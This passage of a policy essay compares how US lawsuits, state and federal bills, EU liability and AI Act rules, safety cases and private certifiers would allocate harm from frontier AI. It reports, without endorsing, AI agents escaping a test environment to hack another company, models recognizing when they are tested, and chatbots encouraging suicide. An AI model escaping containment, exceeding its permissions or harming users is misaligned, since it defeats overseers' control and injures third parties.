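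Another objection is that an AI catastrophe could do more damage than any company could pay for. Weil proposes two remedies. Courts could award very large punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much worse one, and the state could require developers to buy insurance. Because insurers would have to pay for accidents, they would have a reason to refuse reckless developers, who then could not release their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurance would always work this way, because insurers normally cap what they will pay and may be unable to price such an uncertain risk.

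### Suits against developers

Most of the suits pending in the United States concern harm to individual chatbot users, not catastrophes. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several unsettled questions in these cases, starting with whether a chatbot is a product. If it is only a service, as OpenAI suggests in its filings, product liability claims will fail, though the plaintiffs could still argue negligence. In a case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, a court held that the company's chatbot was a product for claims about its design.

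Developers may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, or argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. The judge in the Character Technologies case declined to accept the speech argument at that stage.

Misuse is already a central defense. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company responded that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT failed to recognize the threat in its conversations with the accused gunman. Of these cases, hers is the most similar to the clinic's because the person harmed was not the user.

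State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI without relying on a frontier AI law. Florida's June 2026 suit, which its attorney general called the first by a state, brings claims of negligence, product liability, fraud, unfair trade practices and public nuisance (RTTNews' *Florida Takes Legal Action Against OpenAI And Sam Altman* (2026)). It also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. Florida's complaint opens with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", so a company's safety claims can lead to a suit even where no AI law requires the company to make them.

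California's suit against OpenAI involves the risks closest to those that SB 1047 addressed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

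According to press reports, the suit relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law. These laws fit the incident better than SB 53's false-statement rule, which covers only statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's framework. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation. His office counts at least 80 incidents. If each of those 80 were one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though a court might count differently. The more important remedies he seeks are court orders requiring OpenAI to monitor its models, test them securely, and give up any profits from the practices he challenges (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

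### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would change who can win such cases. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. That would settle the first question in the San Francisco cases for the plaintiffs. *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* (McCarty, 2026) notes that software sold as a service has usually carried less liability than products.

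Hawley has since proposed another bill with Senator Chris Murphy, on hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, a company would be liable for the actions of agents it designed recklessly, and users would be liable for deploying agents recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crime and failed to create reasonable safeguards. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. For an injured person, the bill's main advantage over tort law may therefore be a clearer rule about who is liable for an agent's actions.

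A Senate draft bill reported in September would create a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

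The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

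If the claimant has proved a defect and her damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes causation. Another presumption, for very complex products, could matter a great deal for AI. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or causation after the company has disclosed its evidence, she needs to show only that the defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

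The directive addresses part of the objection about misuse, because a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. But a company can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defense removes some of the incentive Weil wants, since a developer may not have to pay for harm from dangers that science could not yet detect.

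The directive also lets only individuals claim compensation, for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the clinic could not claim for its computers. The clinic would have to sue under national negligence law, where the directive's presumptions do not apply. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, but abandoned it in early 2025.

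## How standards-based regulation works

Standards-based regulation tries to set out what a company should do in a text that the company can read before it builds anything, whereas a jury in a negligence case decides this only after someone has been harmed. The EU AI Act has two tracks. One covers AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring software and medical devices, and relies on harmonised standards. The other covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and relies for now on a Code of Practice.

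### From a request to a legal presumption

The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. A company that sells it must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The Act doesn't specify how accurate a ranking must be or which tests would prove it. EU legislators left such details to technical standards.

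The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every harmonised standard starts with a Commission request that tells the standards bodies which legal requirements to cover. The Commission monitors the drafting but does not write the text. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, lead the drafting for the AI Act. A finished standard gains legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. An annex shows which clause of the standard corresponds to which requirement of the Act.

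That legal effect is the presumption of conformity. Under the Act's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, regulators must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If the hiring company follows only a standard on data quality, it still has to prove that its human oversight is adequate. A regulator can challenge a system that meets the standard, but has to show that the system breaks the law.

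Harmonised standards are voluntary. The company could demonstrate compliance in its own way, but it would then have to persuade the regulator without a presumption of compliance. If the standards bodies fail to produce the standards, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption.

### The declaration and the outside assessor

Before it sells the software, the hiring company must sign an EU declaration of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the declaration to state that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The company must keep it for 10 years and give authorities a copy on request. By drawing it up, the company assumes responsibility for compliance. The declaration must also state that the company issues it under its "sole responsibility", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 5 EU Declaration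 of Conformity*.

The declaration is therefore an attestation, much like the statement of compliance in SB 1047. The main difference is that outsiders wrote the text it refers to. An official who doubts the hiring company's declaration can compare the system with the Act and, if the company relied on a standard, with the standard's clauses, whereas checking a Californian developer's claim to have followed its own framework first requires working out what the developer promised in it. The Act also has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception, although authorities consider intent and negligence when they set a fine.

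Some systems also need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need one. The hiring company can do its own assessment. AI in products such as medical devices falls under the existing law for those products, which often requires an outside assessor.

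Standards can also determine whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI. Otherwise, the manufacturer must pay for an outside assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, the outside assessors, called notified bodies, are themselves presumed to meet the Act's criteria for assessors if they meet the relevant harmonised standards.

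Standards-based regulation doesn't necessarily involve independent checks. The hiring company could sell its software across the EU without an outsider examining it, whereas Illinois will require every large frontier developer to undergo an independent audit each year.

If the declaration turns out to be wrong, authorities can order the company to fix the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. They can also fine a large company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

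### How late standards delayed the law

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Union gave late standards as a main reason for the delay, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Companies could legally have complied without standards, but each would have had to decide for itself what the Act's general phrases meant, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed. Legislators thought this would raise costs too much to justify keeping the original date. Many countries also lacked a working regulator, so drafting the standards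 faster might not have been enough to prevent the delay.

The Commission first proposed that the duties would start once the standards and other support were ready, or on a set date if they were not ready by then. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final text has fixed dates instead. Employees of AI companies help draft the standards, and under the first proposal, slow drafting could have postponed their employers' duties. Fixed dates remove that incentive to delay, but the duties could now start before the standards are ready.

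The delay will affect some systems long after 2027. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the requirements take effect, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, though most software companies will probably want to redesign their products much sooner.

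None of this postponed the duties for general-purpose models, but it shows how a law that relies on standards can stall while standards bodies are still writing them.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. A harmonised standard could create a presumption of conformity with these duties too. Because standards take years to develop, the Act allows for codes of practice, which companies can choose to sign.

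Independent experts drafted the Code in under a year, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, each company writes its own safety framework, including the level of risk it considers acceptable. For each new model, the company sends the AI Office a report on how it applied the framework. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This arrangement is much closer to SB 53 than to a conventional product standard. But outsiders specified the steps companies follow and four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

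A regulator can also judge whether a company did enough. If a company tested its model for only two days before release, California's Attorney General would have to show that the company's framework promised more testing. The EU's AI Office could argue that two days fell short of the Act's duty to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, regardless of what the framework promised.

Signing the Code gives a company less protection than meeting a harmonised standard would. Under the amending regulation, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. A company can demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the Commission can find a breach without first having to disprove a presumption. A company that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies.

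| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed text | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
| Who drafts it | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Independent experts, for the Commission |
| Effect of following it | Presumption of conformity | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| What the company provides | Signed declaration of conformity | Safety framework and a report on each model |
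| Outside assessment | For some products and biometric systems | External evaluators in many cases |
| Duties start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

### The Commission's powers and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. It can formally request documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act, ignoring a formal request or giving misleading information. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

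The July amendments spelled out a separate set of powers over AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. With some exceptions, the AI Office has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to explain its systems. They can also make a company's own promises legally binding, much as SB 53 does with a developer's framework. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day.

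The AI Office can ask for information about these systems by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but if it replies, it can be fined for incorrect or misleading information. It must answer a formal decision, and can also be fined for an incomplete answer. The EU therefore has its own penalties for false statements, and the regulator can choose the questions.

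### American and international standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary risk management framework for AI in January 2023. It describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an international standard from December 2023, goes further because companies can hire an outside body to certify that they meet it. The standard covers a company's management processes. Neither document limits how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model after two days of testing.

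In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI models can do. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with developers on voluntary standards and tests. No US law requires frontier developers in general to meet a NIST standard.

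### Approval before training or release

A stricter kind of regulation would require official permission to train and release a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for the United States, bases its process on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A company planning a training run above a compute threshold would first apply for authorization, submitting details of the model, a forecast of its abilities and agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions for its release.

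The forecast would be about a model that had not yet been trained, like the early certificates in SB 1047. But a wrong forecast would matter less than a wrong certificate, because the regulator would do another review before the model's release.

*Certified Safe* gives an example of why a company's own tests may not be enough. In 1937, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company made a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its taste, appearance and smell, and 633 crates went on sale. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company could truthfully have attested that the medicine had passed every test in its plan. A year later, Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

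The 2024 proposal also cites the FAA's record. At the time, only two people had died in US commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the 346 people killed in two foreign crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had approved the aircraft after delegating much of the certification work to Boeing. The reliability of an approval depends on how well the regulator can check what the company tells it.

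Aircraft engineers also have a much better idea of which tests predict a safe flight. *Certified Safe* counts two related problems among its five main challenges: how to write a complete list of safety requirements for a model, and how to design experiments that reliably show the model meets them. Another challenge is that a company might use an unapproved model internally, where a regulator would be less likely to notice.

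### Principles first, rules later

A regulator could instead start with a broad principle, such as that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level, and make it more specific as knowledge improves. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend this for frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Compared with principles, specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they are less adaptable, become outdated and encourage box-ticking.

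How specific rules should be depends on the subject. Schuett and colleagues think that rules on what developers must report can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Security requirements can be moderately detailed, since national security agencies know a good deal about protecting secrets.

They would keep requirements for testing dangerous capabilities much more general. A tester has to bring out everything a model can do, using carefully written prompts, software tools and sometimes extra training. The best techniques vary between models, and the developer's own staff usually know them best. A procedure that works well on one company's model might miss a dangerous ability in another's. They therefore advise even voluntary standards bodies not to prescribe detailed tests for now.

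Because principles give developers so much discretion, the proposal pairs them with close supervision. Regulators would need access to information and the power to correct inadequate practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. SB 53 does not give California's Attorney General a comparable power to reject a framework whose safeguards are too weak.

The proposal assumes that regulators can assess a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, just as spotting a weak argument is easier than writing a good one. But the proposal also assumes that regulators start with limited expertise, so it calls for them to build capacity urgently. If they don't, nobody will be able to enforce the principle in the law.

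### Safety cases

A safety case is one way for a developer to show that it has met a broad principle. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A safety case sets out what "safe enough" means, why the system meets that test, what evidence supports each claim, and the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

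In one example, a developer argues that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The developer defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least one in ten million that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. It then lists the abilities the model would need to cause such an event and presents test results showing that the model lacks them. The argument allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, and the developer has to write a new argument when that allowance runs out.

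The company whose model gave a novice a little help with a pathogen would have trouble making this argument. It would probably have to argue that its filters were good enough and produce evidence that people could not get around them.

Under SB 53, a developer that sets a danger threshold in its framework and stays below it has complied with the framework, even if the threshold is much too high. A safety case would also require the developer to explain why a model below the threshold is safe. The developer still writes the safety case, but an outsider can reject its reasoning.

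Safety cases spread in industries such as energy and transport after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, when critics argued that compliance with design rules did not make companies think about safety as a whole. In some industries, including nuclear power, a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a license. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Critics say they create false confidence because a good one is very hard to write or review. For instance, no test of a language model can directly measure the yearly risk of one in ten million used in the example, so the developer would have to rely on a chain of assumptions, and a reviewer might miss a weak one.

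### Whether the science is ready

The main objection to standards is that nobody yet knows how to test well for severe AI risks, so a standard written now would lock in weak practice. The claim about testing is hard to dispute. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues described model evaluation as "currently more art than science". Leading models can also recognize tests, which is another problem.

The harm a weak standard would do depends on its legal effect. If the Commission recognized a standard that prescribed two days of testing for pathogen risks, any company that tested for two days would gain a presumption of conformity. The regulator would have to prove that two days was inadequate, and companies would have little reason to test longer. A weak standard could also help a careless company in court. The Code of Practice avoids the first problem because it creates no presumption, which seems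 sensible while the tests are this immature.

Supporters of standards reply, correctly, that standards bodies can revise them. But three years after the Commission requested standards, the EU had to delay its high-risk duties, partly because the first versions were late. The Code took less than a year to write, so this argument is much stronger for codes than for formal standards.

They can also reply that a developer setting a danger threshold in its own plan doesn't know exactly where the danger starts either. The developer does know more about its own model than a standards committee would, and it can change its plan in days. Five developers writing their own plans will probably make different mistakes, whereas a bad standard would spread the same mistake to all of them. But a developer profits from a lenient threshold, and under SB 53 no outsider has to agree that the threshold is low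 enough.

The science is therefore too immature to prescribe exact tests, but that does little to justify letting developers judge their own safety. Standards for security, record-keeping and incident reports depend much less on that science and could already be fairly detailed. For the tests themselves, a safety case that a regulator can reject seems better than either a fixed procedure or a plan that only its developer has approved. The regulator would need enough technical staff to recognize a bad argument. Under the July amendments to the AI Act, the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the amount is left to the EU's budget process.

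## Protection from lawsuits in exchange for published plans or certification

The EU's presumption of conformity helps a company with regulators, whereas several American proposals would limit lawsuits by people its models harm, in return for safety measures. Some require documents that the developer writes itself, and others require a certificate from an outside body. A company that tested its model for only two days could qualify under the first kind if its plan called for no more testing than that, or under the second if its certifier was lenient.

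### Illinois SB 3444

As introduced, SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer published and followed a safety framework, published a report on the model, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A cyberattack that criminals direct themselves would apparently not count.

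Oddly, the threshold lets a developer claim immunity if terrorists use its model to make a biological weapon that injures 100 people, but lets the victims sue for negligence if the weapon injures 99.

The framework must give a "high-level summary" of seven topics, including tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and security. Some of these requirements are minimal. The developer must disclose whether it uses outside assessors, but it can answer that it doesn't. It must describe its danger thresholds, but for each one it need only illustrate what it "may" do if a model reaches that threshold. The report on the model must summarize the test results and the steps the developer took to address any risks. The developer can redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information without explaining the redactions.

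The developer must have followed its framework before releasing the model. The framework must also cover how the developer will monitor the model after deployment, but the requirement to follow it refers only to the period before release. A developer that stopped monitoring a month after release would apparently keep its immunity unless a court found that it had acted recklessly.

The immunity matters most to developers that were careless but not reckless, because a developer that took reasonable care would usually win a negligence suit anyway. It also makes vague plans much more valuable to developers. Under SB 53, a vague plan helps a company avoid a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas under SB 3444 it could help the company avoid paying for a disaster that cost billions.

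The bill also lets a developer skip both documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that already has a similar framework can qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice. That would bring in requirements written by outsiders, but the bill does not expressly require the developer to have kept the agreement.

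A developer could also qualify for immunity through an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. The developer must certify this agreement to the Attorney General, and a materially false or misleading certificate would violate the act, though the bill sets no penalty. Compliance with another state's similar safety law also counts, so a developer that obeyed SB 53 could argue that it already qualified for immunity in Illinois.

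### The dispute over SB 3444

OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. An Anthropic lobbyist called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. It would also set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Both bills would use published plans, but SB 3444 would reduce developers' liability, while SB 3261 would make them liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

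Two law professors told Munis that SB 3444 required too little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Lior's first point holds only if courts treat frontier AI like explosives, which they have not yet done. But SB 3444 would give developers more protection than even ordinary negligence law does. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability for AI developers, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

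Experts expected the bill to fail, and in May 2026 the legislature passed SB 315 instead, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). That law leaves victims' existing rights to sue intact.

### The RISE Act

A federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would make a similar exchange. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would give developers immunity for errors their AI products make when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses the products to serve a client.

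To qualify, a developer must publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results and limitations, as well as the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. It must also tell professionals about known ways the product fails. A developer would lose the immunity for reckless or willful misconduct, but not for carelessness.

The RISE Act sets stricter requirements for these documents than SB 3444 does. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it misses that deadline, it loses immunity for later harm that the delay causes.

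Suppose a doctor asks an AI product to check a prescription, the product misses a dangerous drug interaction, and the patient is injured. If the developer met the conditions for protection, the patient could not recover damages from it. She could still sue the doctor for relying on the product carelessly. Sen. Cynthia Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denied that the bill gives AI "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals remain responsible for their advice. But if the doctor took reasonable care, the patient would bear the loss even if the developer had been careless.

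### Dean Ball's licensed certifiers

Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who gave the phishing email example, proposes a different exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would certify the company against its standards and audit it every year. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

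A developer would lose this safe harbour if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence (a much worse failure than ordinary carelessness). The certifier could also withdraw the protection if the developer broke the standards. The commission could revoke the license of a certifier that neglected its job.

The safe harbour would not protect a developer whose model escaped from the developer's own test environment and defrauded people, because nobody else would have misused the model. It also would not protect the developer from suits under statutes such as consumer protection laws. The text of SB 3444 puts neither limit on its immunity, though the immunity applies only to critical harms.

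Ball argues that tort law is poorly suited to handling misuse of a general-purpose technology. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will become as basic as phone service. Negligence law asks whether a harm was foreseeable, but it is hard to name a misuse of human-level intelligence that its developer could not foresee. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases reached them.

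The comparison with the phone company is only partly convincing, because an AI model may supply expertise that a fraudster lacks, while a phone line only carries his words. Foreseeable misuse alone would also not make a developer liable, since the victim would still have to prove carelessness and causation. Ball himself notes that industries with this kind of protection are often among the most heavily regulated, but his system would regulate only developers that chose to join.

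### How California's SB 813 lost its liability protection

California considered a similar plan for certifiers. *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, though he wrote that the views in it were his own.

The first version of the bill about AI, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the Attorney General designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. A company sued over personal injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified at the time of the injury. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct.

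That was broader than Ball's safe harbour, because it also covered reckless developers and was not limited to misuse by others. In April 2025, the law firm Pillsbury suggested that certification could be a "strategic asset" that brought legal protection.

A later version replaced this defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could overcome with contrary evidence. The presumption would have helped developers less than it might seem, because a victim suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It would probably have mainly given a certificate more weight in close cases.

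The January 2026 version removed the presumption too. It gave the Attorney General's role to a new state commission, which the legislature later dropped. The Assembly approved SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 37 to 0. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

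The signed text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbor, affirmative defense or presumption of care. In a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failure to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability. The act mostly confirms how courts already treat industry standards. An audit that found serious problems could even help the victim.

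The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for these certifiers, now called independent verification organizations. Developers don't have to hire one, so they have less reason to seek certification than under the first AI version, although some may want it as evidence of care or to reassure customers. Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited from 2028 anyway, and the California agency must try to let companies reuse audits that meet substantially similar requirements.

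### One attack under each rule

Suppose a developer's framework promises two days of testing for biological risks, when a reasonable company would spend ten. The developer keeps its promise and publishes a summary of the results, and a licensed certifier approves it. A terrorist group then uses the model to make a biological weapon, which kills or seriously injures 120 people and causes $300 million in losses. The terrorists have no money. A court finds that the developer was careless, but not grossly negligent or reckless, and that longer testing would have prevented the attack.

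Under ordinary negligence law, the developer has to pay. It can show the jury its framework and certificate, but neither is a complete defense. Under SB 3444, it pays nothing because it published its plan and followed it. It also pays nothing under Ball's full safe harbour, because it had a certificate and someone else misused the model.

| Rule | What earns protection | Who bears the $300 million loss |
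|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Nothing, though a plan or certificate can be evidence of care | Developer |
| SB 3444 | Published plan and report, and adherence to the plan | Victims |
| Ball's full safe harbour | Certification | Victims |
| SB 813, first AI version | Certification | Victims |
| SB 813, second AI version | Certification, which creates a rebuttable presumption of care | Developer, if the victims rebut the presumption |
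| SB 813 as signed | Nothing, though an audit can be evidence | Developer |

If the victims have health or property insurance, their insurers bear some of the loss. If the court had not found causation, which is often the hardest part of the case, the victims would bear the loss under every rule in the table.

SB 3444 and Ball's proposal would differ more if the plan had promised ten days of testing and the developer had tested for only two. The developer would then have lost its immunity under SB 3444. Under Ball's proposal, it might have kept its protection if the certifier hadn't noticed, unless it had deceived the certifier or a court found gross negligence. But a competent certifier could have refused to certify a developer whose plan promised only two days. SB 3444 gives no outsider that power, so it deals better with developers who break their plans than with those whose plans are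 weak.

### Competition between certifiers

A certifier can correct a weak plan only if it is willing to demand changes from the developer that pays it. Under Ball's proposal, several certifiers would compete for developers' business. He thinks competition would keep costs down and produce better ways to check compliance, and that some certifiers could specialize in areas such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But developers may also choose whichever certifier is least demanding.

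Ball's main safeguard is that if the commission revoked a certifier's license, all of that certifier's clients would lose their protection. If a lax certifier approves two companies and one causes a disaster, the other could lose its protection too, so both have a reason to avoid that certifier. Ball admits this is a "blunt instrument" and says its purpose is to reserve revocation for serious misconduct.

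The deterrent effect of revoking certifiers' licenses would depend on how often the commission did it. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year in testing and has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its license, which would end the developer's protection. The developer comes out ahead unless losing protection would cost it more than $1 billion. If it could get a new certificate elsewhere within a few months, the loss would probably be much smaller. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the largest certifier's license, because that could strip most of the industry of protection at once.

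Other safeguards don't depend on a disaster. The commission would audit and relicense certifiers regularly, and Ball suggests limits on staff with industry experience and rules requiring them to sell their shares in AI companies. He also thinks lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by how many harmful incidents their clients' models cause. This would work better for common frauds than for rare catastrophes, because a lax certifier might go decades without one.

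California's final act bans certifiers from accepting fees that depend on the result of an assessment. This removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable assessment, but certifiers still have a reason to be lenient with clients they want to keep.

Certifiers also need enough authority to discipline their clients. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a commentary on the 2025 version of the bill, supported limited protection for certified developers as an alternative to heavier regulation. But it warned about a 2024 ruling on FINRA, a private body that oversees US stockbrokers. An appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm was likely to succeed in its claim that expulsion without that review was unlawful. A developer that lost its safe harbour might bring a similar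 challenge, which is a good reason to let a public body review decisions to remove that protection.

### Protection that outlasts good practice

Safety methods that are reasonable when a developer earns its protection may be inadequate a year later. Suppose researchers publish a simple way around a model's filters in March, and the developer's next audit is in November. A certificate based on the old filters could protect the developer from lawsuits for those eight months, although a jury might think a reasonable company would have fixed the filters within weeks.

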